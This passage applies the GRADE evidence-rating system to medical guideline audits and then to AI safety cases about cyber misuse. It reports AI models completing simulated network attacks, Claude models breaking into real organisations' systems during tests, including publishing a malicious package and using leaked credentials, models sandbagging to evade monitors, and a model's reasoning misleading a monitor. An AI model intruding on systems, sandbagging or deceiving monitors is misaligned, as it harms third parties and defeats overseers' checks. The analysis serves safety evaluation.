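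*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined Ireland's national guidelines. Eight of the 29 used GRADE, and these contained 202 graded recommendations, 151 of them strong. The team classed 96 of the strong recommendations as discordant, including 18 for which the panels had no studies at all. They set those 18 aside and compared the other 78 with GRADE's exceptions. They report in the text that 55 fitted an exception, although a table in the same paper lists 57. Most of the 23 that fitted none concerned local procedures, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

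| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Those with low or very low certainty | Those that fit an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 289 | 160 (55%) | 25 of 160 (16%) |
| Endocrine Society | 206 | 121 (59%) | 35 of 121 (29%) |
| US heart disease | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 of 232 (11%) |
| US cancer | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 of 122 (33%) |
| Irish national (excluding advice with no studies) | 133 | 78 (59%) | 55 of 78 (71%) |

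The Irish panels look much better than the others, partly because of their subjects. Half of the eight guidelines dealt with emergencies such as sepsis and severe bleeding during surgery, and the life-threatening exception accounted for nearly two thirds of the matches. None of the guidelines cited an exception, and the auditors chose which ones applied after the fact. The 71% therefore measures how often a panel could have justified its advice, and panels may have considered whether an exception applied less often than that.

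The number of mistakes also depends on how they are defined. Yao and colleagues called every discordant recommendation outside the exceptions inappropriate, which gave 89% for heart disease and 67% for cancer. By that definition, 135 of WHO's 160 discordant recommendations (84%) would be inappropriate, but Alexander and colleagues objected to the strength of only 73 (46%). Yao and colleagues used the 73 when they compared their results with WHO's, which makes WHO look better than it would if the same definition were applied to both.

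Their stricter test probably overstates the harm. One of their examples of an inappropriate recommendation is that doctors should estimate a patient's individual risks when considering heart valve surgery. Few doctors would defend operating without doing so, and a GRADE panel could reasonably have issued this as a good practice statement. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for such statements. The numbers of recommendations that should have been conditional are therefore probably below 206 and 82, though nobody has worked out by how much.

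Of the 354 discordant recommendations in the American guidelines, 302 favoured an intervention. This is harder to excuse, because most of GRADE's exceptions support advice against an intervention or a choice of the safer option. It is also possible to follow the rule. UpToDate, an online reference work for doctors that uses GRADE, made strong recommendations in only 8% of the cases where certainty was low or very low, according to Yao and colleagues, while WHO did so in 53%.

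An audit of this kind is possible only if a guideline shows which evidence supports which advice. Dahm, Holten and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of European Association of Urology Guidelines 2023*, found that most European urology guidelines do not. Two researchers independently checked all 20 guidelines, which contain 1,985 recommendations, against six criteria for the proper use of GRADE. All 20 divided their advice into strong and weak (GRADE's other word for conditional). Only one, on preventing blood clots after surgery, met the other five criteria, which cover how panels rate the evidence and use it to reach a recommendation.

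The other 19 guidelines used an older scale of evidence levels. Most listed their evidence in separate tables without linking it to particular recommendations. The prostate cancer guideline had 175 recommendations and 21 statements of evidence. Dahm and colleagues write that nearly four in ten strong recommendations rested on evidence from the lower levels, but that figure is the share of graded evidence statements at those levels. Without links between evidence and recommendations, a reader cannot tell how many of the 1,243 strong recommendations had weak support.

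The guideline on blood clots, which followed GRADE fully, had the lowest share of strong recommendations, 18% compared with 63% overall. This suggests that many of the strong recommendations in other guidelines might not remain strong if they were properly rated, though one guideline on one subject cannot show that following GRADE caused the lower share.

### Avoiding a rating

Some organisations label part of their advice "consensus-based". The American heart and cancer societies instruct their panels to use evidence when there is enough of it and expert consensus when there is not. Yao and colleagues object that every panel has to interpret evidence and reach a consensus, so the label does not describe a different method. They think it allows panels to be less disciplined.

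Their figures fit this explanation. Among heart disease recommendations with low-quality evidence, 56% of those labelled consensus were inappropriately strong, compared with 31% of those labelled evidence-based. For cancer, the figures were 25% and 9%. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, the consensus label was associated with 2.6 times the odds of an inappropriately strong recommendation for heart disease and 5.1 times the odds for cancer, though the cancer estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 1.6 to 16). The label may also have less effect than these figures suggest, because panels may use it more often for routine matters that nobody would study, such as assessing a patient before surgery.

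Panels can also avoid a low certainty rating by issuing a good practice statement. GRADE reserves these statements for advice whose benefits are obvious, such as cleaning the skin before an injection, and one test is whether the alternative would sound absurd. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, describes how panels misuse them. A panel commissions a systematic review, expecting it to support a strong recommendation. The reviewers find little direct evidence and rate its certainty as low, which would normally lead to a conditional recommendation. The panel then issues the same advice as a good practice statement, which has no certainty rating.

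Norris argues that panels should never make this switch. If a question needed a review of the research, the answer should remain a recommendation with a rating, however weak the evidence. She approves of how guideline developers handled covid-19 in early 2020. They had no direct evidence about the new virus, so they drew on studies of related viruses and called the results recommendations.

Norris gives no count of how often panels switch labels this way. The 29 good practice statements among WHO's discordant recommendations are examples of the opposite mistake, which is easier to measure. Those panels searched for direct evidence on questions that nobody would bother to study, found almost none, and gave sound advice a low rating.

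Norris partly blames GRADE's own guidance. Its criteria for good practice statements are vague. It also has no general method for rating a chain of linked evidence, so a panel that is confident in every link may see a good practice statement as the only way to give firm advice. She proposes sorting these statements by their basis, such as scientific fundamentals, practical experience or human rights, but neither panels nor readers have tested the scheme.

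### Mistakes in the ratings

When judging whether studies disagree, some reviewers rely too heavily on I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between study results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. I² does not measure whether those differences are large enough to matter.

Suppose the claim is that a treatment prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients. One large trial finds 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 16 to 24, and another finds 27 fewer, with an interval from 23 to 31. Both intervals lie well above the threshold, so the difference between the trials is no reason to lower the rating. Many reviewers would still see serious inconsistency, because I² is about 83%. They can avoid this mistake by plotting the results and checking whether the estimates are close, whether their intervals overlap, and whether they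 fall on the same side of the threshold.

Reviewers also neglect the number of patients. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of trials in which steroids shortened hospital stays for people with flare-ups of chronic lung disease by 1.42 days, with an interval from 0.65 to 2.2. The trials had 602 patients between them, which may be too few even though the whole interval shows a benefit. A single trial designed to detect a difference of one day would need 364, 636 or 754 patients, depending on which trial reviewers use to estimate how much lengths of stay vary. Schünemann and colleagues would therefore consider lowering the rating, although 602 patients would be enough to detect a difference of 1.5 days.

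The decision to lower a rating can be borderline. In one comparison of malaria treatments, the trials had too few patients to detect a 25% reduction in risk but enough to detect a 30% reduction, so lowering the rating by one level was only just reasonable. If the reviewers record only the final level, readers cannot tell this case from one where the trials had a tenth of the patients they needed.

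Low certainty is also easy to misread as proof that a treatment does nothing. In the 11-patient trial of probiotics for Crohn's disease, four of the five patients who took probiotics went into remission, as did five of the six who did not. The ratio of the two rates is 0.96, close to no effect, but its confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 1.69, so probiotics might reduce the chance of remission by 44% or increase it by 69%. To conclude that probiotics do not help, a panel would need an interval narrow enough to exclude any benefit that patients would care about.

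### Why panels want to give firm advice

*A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016) reports interviews with members of panels that had made discordant recommendations. Some doubted that conditional recommendations were useful, or feared that readers would ignore them. Others mentioned political considerations. Some were certain that the treatment worked even though they had rated the evidence low, and the interviewers thought this certainty was sometimes justified.

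In *Senior GRADE methodologists encounter challenges as part of WHO guideline development panels*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2016) interviewed five methodologists who advise such panels. The methodologists described resistance to GRADE's rules and blamed financial and other conflicts of interest among panel members. However, all five had published on GRADE, so they are not neutral witnesses, and the wider evidence on conflicts of interest is inconclusive. Lima and colleagues cite a review in which guidelines with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour a treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69.

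The fear that readers ignore conditional advice has some support. Chong and colleagues cite a study in which countries adopted WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. Governments may be responding to the label, or panels may tend to make strong recommendations about things governments already want to do.

Another defence is that clinicians need an answer. The US Preventive Services Task Force has written that "decision makers do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence". Schünemann and colleagues agree that panels should nearly always recommend something, because a busy doctor will rarely study the evidence as closely as a panel does, but they argue that the recommendation should be conditional. The doctor then still gets an answer and learns that it may not suit every patient. A panel can also recommend using a promising treatment only in research, provided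 that more studies could greatly reduce the uncertainty and would be worth their cost.

Some panels instead justify strong recommendations by appealing to patients' values. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* contains strong recommendations without high-quality evidence. The panel believed that almost all patients would accept extra pills, temporary stomach upsets and a very small added risk of lactic acidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) to limit their weight gain. The panel may be right about what patients want, but its argument assumes that the drug works well enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Under GRADE, the argument would be acceptable if the evidence for that assumption were of moderate quality, but usually not if it were of low quality.

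Public health panels sometimes have a better case for making strong recommendations on weak evidence. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* collects their reasons. One is that an intervention is already in wide use and causes no known harm, which leaves researchers little reason to study it. For example, WHO recommends that people planning a pregnancy should have the option of managing their own folic acid supplements. This recommendation does not fit neatly into any of GRADE's five situations, but the panel would have little to regret if it were wrong, which is GRADE's reason for allowing exceptions.

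Alexander considers two other ways the panels could be right and GRADE wrong. Observational studies may deserve more trust than GRADE gives them, so much of the evidence behind discordant recommendations may be better than its rating. Or overconfident advice that people follow may do more good than careful advice they ignore.

Following the second argument creates problems for other people. Alexander points out that a strong recommendation encourages health officials to stop asking whether a measure suits their country, and officials in poor countries have to choose between many worthwhile programmes. Yao and colleagues add that a strong recommendation can hold back the trials that would settle the question. The strong label also works only while readers trust it. A ministry that learned that more than half of WHO's strong recommendations rested on weak evidence would have good reason to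 start ignoring strong recommendations too.

### Agreement, stability and automation

The American and Irish audits used the panels' certainty ratings without reassessing them. Some discordant recommendations may therefore rest on better evidence than the panels thought, as 33 of WHO's did. The kappa scores that Yao and colleagues report measure agreement about whether a recommendation fitted an exception, so they don't show whether two people would rate the same evidence alike.

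Mustafa and colleagues concluded that two trained raters can rate the certainty of evidence reliably with GRADE, and more reliably than by intuition. But raters can agree and still be wrong. If a "high" rating is accurate, later studies will seldom change the estimate much. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this and found that the ratings poorly predicted which estimates would stay stable. The ratings are still useful as a record of what is wrong with the evidence, but readers should not treat "high" as a known probability that an estimate will hold.

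The GRADE Working Group is now trying to automate part of the rating process. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz et al., 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool that applies explicit rules to each of GRADE's reasons for changing a rating, under human oversight. GRADE experts have checked the rules, and the developers are evaluating a first version before they seek the group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later.

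Such a tool could check the number of patients every time, which human reviewers forget to do. It could also spread a mistake widely, for instance if its rule for inconsistency relied too much on I². And because it rates only certainty, it would not have prevented the most common error the audits found, which panels made after rating the evidence.

### The same errors in a deployment decision

A company deciding whether to release the chatbot described earlier could make all of these mistakes. If it opened the chatbot to everyone after a single rehearsal of account closures, it would be making the equivalent of a strong recommendation on weak evidence. Low certainty about such an important subclaim would normally justify at most a limited release to vetted customers. The company could avoid rating that subclaim by calling it "expert consensus" or "standard industry practice". It might dismiss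 two rounds of filter tests because their failure rates differed by more than chance, even if both rates were far below the acceptable limit. It might also trust a round of tests without checking whether it was large enough to detect a failure rate that matters. If a dozen novices with the chatbot did no better on a biology task than a dozen without it, the company might conclude that the chatbot gives no help, although such a small trial could easily miss a substantial effect. GRADE's exceptions would rarely justify a firm decision to release. The exception for life-threatening situations fits an urgent repair to a safeguard better than a product launch, and the exception for catastrophic harm would support a firm decision to withhold the chatbot even if the evidence of danger were weak.

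## Rating the subclaims of a cyber-misuse safety case

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues break down a safety case about cyberattacks in much more detail than the chatbot example. Most of the team worked at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, or at AISI. The template sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be much use to attackers. They call this an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even with every safeguard switched off. They chose it because it was the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and because most developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out.

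### From a broad claim to a test score

The template's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical threshold for "unacceptable". They argued that nobody could yet evaluate such thresholds reliably, and that a number would have made the evidence look more rigorous than it was.

The cyber-misuse safety case splits its top claim into two subclaims, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Conventional attacks resemble known ones, so a developer can list them and test whether the model helps with them. Nobody can write such tests in advance for novel attacks, because they don't resemble anything known. The two subclaims cover all attacks, since every attack is either conventional or novel.

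For conventional attacks, the developer starts with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the AI model enables a "technical non-expert" to match a more skilled attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice", at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers test the easiest risk models. They reason that an AI model that cannot help with those will probably not help with harder ones.

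A developer can't let a model attack a real power grid as a test, so the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system, because a computer can grade them. The developer also needs a threshold score, ideally from experiments that record how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model. Next, the developer has the model attempt the tasks alone or with some human oversight, or runs an uplift experiment in which people attempt them with the model's help. Finally, the developer has to show that a low score reflects a weak model and not a failure to elicit everything the model can do.

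A claim about national cyber risk therefore rests on a result such as "the model scored below the apprentice threshold on the vulnerability tasks". The claim can be false even if the score is accurate, for instance if the tasks are a poor guide to real attacks.

For novel attacks, the template calls for evidence that the developer monitors for them, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can quickly take the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template has no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. The claim in the template's diagram is that the system "poses no risk" of a novel attack, but all the evidence is about what the developer would do after one. A reviewer would therefore have to rate the evidence as very indirect, or ask the developer to claim only that it would notice a novel attack and respond in time.

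Even the narrower claim is open to doubt. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread faster than anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. The pause is some evidence that a developer will accept a costly delay, but pausing a training run is easier than withdrawing a model from paying customers.

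### Why the strongest models need another argument

The inability argument no longer works for the strongest models. It requires the developer to show that the capability is absent, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported in August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests had settled the question by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold in its safety framework. It released the model two days later.

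The case for that release rested on safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (smaller models that screen for misuse), limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and monitored the model's actions. OpenAI says an internal safety group reviews both kinds of claim, in separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, before recommending whether to deploy it.

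The risks have also widened. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that attacks by AI systems acting on their own were speculative, and wrote the template for human attackers. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions the model takes with no malicious user involved.

A developer of a smaller model can still argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm in question. For the strongest models, the subclaims about safeguards and monitoring most need rating.

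### Indirectness

Each of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating has an equivalent in AI testing. Indirectness is probably the most common, because proxy tasks are indirect by design.

UK AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems.

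This mismatch should lower the rating of a claim that the model can break into well-defended networks, because the test was too easy. It should not lower the rating of a claim that the model cannot do so, because a model that fails on an undefended network is unlikely to succeed on a defended one.

Test results also become indirect when the model changes. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that about a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A safety case written in April could have correctly included the claim that no model had ever completed Cooling Tower, but by mid-May that claim was false. Companies that build products on another developer's model may not learn that their evidence is out of date. Lee, Zhu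 and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the supplier can update the model without telling them.

The tested configuration may also differ from the one on sale. OpenAI ran its published capability tests on a version of Astra with special access to cyber functions, which ordinary users do not get. This is a cautious way to test a claim about ability, because it shows the model at its most dangerous, but it would be the wrong way to test a claim about the safeguards that ordinary users face. *AgentStripes* addresses this problem by giving at most 1 out of 3 to a safeguard that the software offers but the release does not switch on.

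Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests from an outside supplier. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

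Until someone noticed the error, a reviewer would have had no reason to rate these tests lower for their setting. A rating can reflect only the flaws that raters know about, so a "high" rating depends on someone having checked that the test was what it seemed to be.

Anthropic's other evidence, its pre-release audits, had a related weakness. The audits had not led Anthropic to expect misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, so the audits were only indirect evidence of how a model would behave in one.

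### Risk of bias

In a test for dangerous abilities, weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Goemans and colleagues note that a model's score can rise dramatically if testers give it tools, extra training on similar tasks, or software that lets it work through many steps. They recommend that testers continue until further effort brings little improvement. A developer that tries a few prompts in an afternoon and records a low score has learned little about what a determined attacker could get from the model. But if the model scores high after the same afternoon, weak elicitation is no reason to doubt the result, because better elicitation would only have raised the score. Reviewers of the primaquine trials reasoned the same way about the direction of bias.

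A model could also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can underperform in evaluations without detection when testers push it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but a low score from a model that can sandbag is weaker evidence than the same score from one that can't.

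Models that recognise tests cause a similar problem. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better when they believe the stakes are real, but Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and a reviewer would have good reason to lower the rating of any claim that rested on them.

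Developers mostly grade their own models, and Anthropic's handling of the incidents shows how this can go wrong even when a company reports in good faith. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It acknowledged that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

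Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff so that METR could run its own investigation. Such access is a reason not to lower a rating, and so is outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes alignment tests by AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research.

### Inconsistency

Anthropic also checked which of its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that ship with one of its products would have blocked all three. The classifiers for dangerous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two. A newer set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two.

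A reviewer who pooled these results into the single claim that "monitoring catches serious misbehaviour" would have to consider lowering its rating for inconsistency. But Anthropic found that the miss occurred because Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor, too, to treat everything as simulated. When a disagreement between results can be explained, reviewers using GRADE usually separate the groups, as they did with the trials of neck artery surgery. Here that means rating each monitoring system separately and giving less credit to monitors that depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. With only three incidents, none of the resulting ratings could be high.

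### Imprecision

Suppose testers try 60 times to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a cyberattack, and fail every time. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. The tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a safeguard failure rate above about 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

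If no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible failure rate. Testers therefore need about 300 attempts without a success to rule out a failure rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%. If one attempt out of 60 succeeds, the highest plausible rate rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

Many tests of AI models are small. AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview were 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, with 95% confidence intervals of 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. Two equally capable models could easily differ by this much. The results for Cooling Tower are just as few but more informative, because a single success disproves a claim that a model cannot do something.

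Fixing one problem with a benchmark can make its results less precise. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers to its exploit benchmark during training, so it built a second one from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too. But with only 20 flaws, a weaker model that failed them all could still have had a true success rate as high as 14% on similar flaws.

### Selective reporting

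Medical reviewers worry about trials that companies never publish. A developer can similarly run many tests and report only the reassuring ones. It can also choose tasks that its model is bad at, and Goemans and colleagues list this temptation as a weakness of their own template.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything*, a November 2026 literature review of routing methods, shows how common selective reporting is in machine-learning research. Of 2,184 studies with an empirical comparison, 27% had a high risk of bias in their choice of outcomes to report. Most of these did not report the resources used by a method that added computation or that its developers had called efficient, and 184 reported results only for selected settings.

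Records of misuse are selective for a different reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that its monitoring catches some attackers, but not what share it catches, because the report can't include undetected attackers. What a company finds also depends on how extensively it searches. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million and found no others as severe.

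Developers can reduce the problem by publishing test plans in advance and recording later changes. OpenAI (2026) noted in the Astra card's change log that it had updated some alignment evaluations after release, and it added an appendix with the model's results on the new versions.

### A worked rating

The company, evidence and numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. The company wants to sell a mid-sized model through its website, and argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous, that safeguards would block misuse anyway, and that staff would catch whatever got through. Each subclaim includes a threshold.

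| | Ability | Safeguards | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaim | With safeguards off, the model can carry out fewer than 1 in 10 of the attacks that a cybersecurity apprentice can | Safeguards stop at least 99 in 100 attempts to get help with an attack | Staff stop at least 9 in 10 misuse campaigns before they do serious harm |
| Evidence | An outside team spent six weeks on elicitation, and the model completed 0 of 40 tasks | Outside testers made 60 attempts in two weeks, and none succeeded | In eight months, staff found and stopped 14 campaigns that used the company's previous model |
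| Starting level | High: a controlled test | High: a controlled test | Low: records of events that nobody controlled |
| Risk of bias | No change: outsiders ran and scored the test | No change: outsiders ran and scored the test | Down one: the monitoring staff judged their own speed |
| Inconsistency | No change: the model scored zero on both sets of tasks | No change: two teams of testers got the same result | No change: there is only one set of records |
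| Indirectness | Down one: the company trained the model further after the test | Down one: attackers will have far longer than two weeks | Down one: the new model is more capable and may attract other attackers |
| Imprecision | No change: 0 of 40 rules out rates above about 7%, and the limit is 10% | Down one: 0 of 60 allows a failure rate of about 5%, and the limit is 1% | Not calculable: nobody knows how many campaigns staff missed |
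| Selective reporting | No change: the company published the task list first | No change: the testers reported every attempt | Down one: missed campaigns leave no record |
| **Certainty** | **Moderate** | **Low** | **Very low** |

The monitoring subclaim reaches "very low", the lowest rating, after a single downgrade. The other two downgrades are still worth recording, because fixing only one of the three problems would not raise the rating.

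The company can use each column to decide what to do next. It could repeat the ability test on the version it plans to sell, and pay for about 300 attempts on the safeguards instead of 60, over a longer period. For monitoring, it could hire people to stage misuse campaigns without telling the staff. If staff caught all of about 30 staged campaigns in time, the company could say with 95% confidence that they would catch at least 90% of campaigns like those. This would also be a controlled test, so the evidence would start with a rating of high.

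Reasonable reviewers could disagree with parts of the table. One might lower the safeguards subclaim by two levels for indirectness, to "very low", because two weeks is much shorter than the life of a product. Another might excuse the extra training in the ability column if it had nothing to do with computing. Sixty attempts are too few to show that the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts, though they may well do so.

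### What should start at high

Nobody can randomly assign which countries receive a new AI model, so on a strict reading of GRADE's rule for non-randomised studies, almost all the evidence in a safety case would start at "low". All three subclaims in the invented example would then end at "very low", and the table would no longer show that the evidence on ability is much better than the evidence on monitoring.

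A strict reading would make one exception, for uplift experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without the model. These would start at high but lose at least one level for indirectness, because the volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. Such experiments are valuable, but Goemans and colleagues describe them as expensive and hard to do well.

A better reason to depart from the strict rule is that confounding does not affect tests of a model on a fixed set of tasks. GRADE rates non-randomised studies lower because of confounding, but here the tester controls the conditions and can repeat the test on an exact copy of the model. GRADE already relaxes its rule where confounding is not a threat, as with the study of bleeding after colonoscopy. In the worked table, evidence therefore starts at high if testers controlled the conditions and the result could have contradicted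 the claim, and at low if it consists of records, analogies or opinions.

The objection to this rule is that it gives a developer's in-house benchmark the same starting rating as a large medical trial. The final rating then depends on whether reviewers are willing to lower it, mainly for indirectness. GRADE lets them take off at most two levels for indirectness, and reviewers under pressure to approve a release may take off only one.

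*AgentStripes* leaves less to the reviewers' judgment. Its judges cannot inflate the evidence level, because it depends on where the supporting material was found. A statement in the documentation counts for less than code or configuration, and higher levels require someone to have run the system. But the level reflects only what kind of check somebody made, so a careless run of an irrelevant test could get a higher level than a careful reading of the relevant code. A safety case could use such a scheme to set the starting level and GRADE's criteria to adjust it.

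### Whether everything ends up low

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* is so far the best test of applying GRADE's criteria to AI. It covers 2,289 studies and rates the certainty of its own main findings. Four findings compare families of methods, for instance on whether methods that blend several components improve quality more often than methods that pick one. The review team rated certainty low for one of these comparisons and very low for the other three.

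The low ratings seem to reflect flaws in the studies more than a strict starting level. According to the review's methods section, comparisons start at low, but according to a note to the table of ratings, every finding starts at high and loses one level for each serious concern. The published ratings fit the note. The best-supported comparison has two such concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, and is rated low. It would have been rated very low if it had started at low.

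The studies have serious flaws. The reviewers judged 38% of them to be at high risk of bias. Only 25% reported repeated runs or any other measure of how much their results varied. Of the studies that used pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the models had already seen the test questions. Across all the families, methods with better quality appeared to save less computation, with a correlation of −0.54. That correlation shrank to −0.13 among studies in named journals and conferences, which the team counted as inconsistency.

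However, the team gave a moderate rather than low rating to the descriptive finding that most systems pick one component instead of blending several. Certainty depends partly on how much a claim asserts, so a developer could get higher ratings by making its claims very narrow. "The model failed these 40 tasks on 3 June" might deserve a high rating, but it would not help anyone decide whether to release the model. Reviewers should therefore settle the wording of each subclaim based on what the decision requires, before they look at the results.

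GRADE also raises ratings for very large effects, and safety cases could do something similar. If apprentices solve 60% of the tasks and the model solves 1%, better elicitation would have to improve the model's performance enormously to close the gap. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds so that a somewhat better attempt by a real attacker does not produce a dangerous ability. But a wide margin is reassuring only about the version tested, and the Cooling Tower results show how quickly a new version can gain an ability.

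Some subclaims will still be rated low after all this, and many of those ratings will be accurate. When two companies both rate monitoring as very low, readers can still tell from the stated reasons whether a company has tried staged campaigns or has only a list of the attackers it caught.

### Adversaries and rare catastrophes

GRADE's criteria suit average effects. A drug that works for 91.5% of patients is a good drug, but attackers, unlike patients, search for ways to make a safeguard fail. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model. If a request that gets through 8.5% of the time were repeated independently ten times, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. This calculation ignores the other safeguards behind the refusals and OpenAI's monitoring for accounts that keep trying, both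 of which reduce the danger. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which understates the danger because an attacker who finds an approach that works can reuse it and share it with others.

When the threat is an adversary, a claim about effort is more useful than a claim about averages. A company could claim, for example, that a skilled team with 500 hours would find no reliable way past the safeguards. Reviewers could then judge imprecision by the number of teams and hours, so a thousand nearly identical prompts would no longer count as a thousand trials. They could judge indirectness by how closely the testers resembled the attackers of concern.

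Claims about rare catastrophes are even harder to support. Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit for mass-casualty events of a 1 in 10 million chance per year. Dividing 3 by that number gives 30 million years, which is how long a system would have to operate without such an event before its record alone could show that the risk is below the limit. Any direct evidence for the claim will therefore be extremely imprecise, whatever the developer does. The developer can only support it with narrower, testable subclaims and an argument that joins them.

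Adversaries also learn, so a safeguard's rating becomes less reliable over time, as the evidence from the covid-19 antibody trials did when the virus changed. OpenAI reruns old tests to check that known ways around its safeguards still fail, and runs new rounds of testing to look for others. The rating should include the date of the last new round, and the company should lower the rating if too long passes without another.

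## Combining the ratings: an incident-response argument

In the worked table, one subclaim is rated moderate, one low and one very low. An executive deciding on the release needs to know what the three ratings amount to together. GRADE would use the lowest. In a safety case, the lowest rating can be far too generous or far too harsh, depending on how the subclaims support the claim above them.

Barrett and colleagues (2025) expanded the part of the cyber-misuse template that deals with novel attacks. They considered the claim that a developer will detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this claim.

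| Step | Subclaim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 48% |
| Revision | Staff update the safety case within five days of detecting the attack | 81% |
| Removal | The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 56% |

The team made up these figures to illustrate the method, and each is the product of two others. For removal, they assumed 80% confidence that a successful drill shows the developer can act within a day, and 70% confidence in the sideclaim that the drill resembled real conditions. Multiplying the two gives 56%.

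### Three answers from the same figures

The lowest-rating rule gives 48% for the seven-day claim. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%. A third method adds up the doubts (52%, 19% and 44%), which total 115% and leave no confidence in the claim.

The sum of doubts is the most cautious of the three rules. If the response fails whenever any step fails, its chance of failure cannot exceed the sum of the steps' separate chances of failing. It equals that sum only if no two steps ever fail together. Barrett and colleagues write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent, but independent failures sometimes coincide. The lowest-rating rule is the most optimistic. The chance that all three steps succeed cannot exceed the chance that detection succeeds, and the two are equal only if revision and removal succeed every time detection does. Without knowing how the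 steps are related, an assessor can say only that the chance of all three succeeding is between zero and 48%.

In this case the assessor does know. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show that the product is exactly right here, because each step presupposes the one before. The chain rule of probability is:

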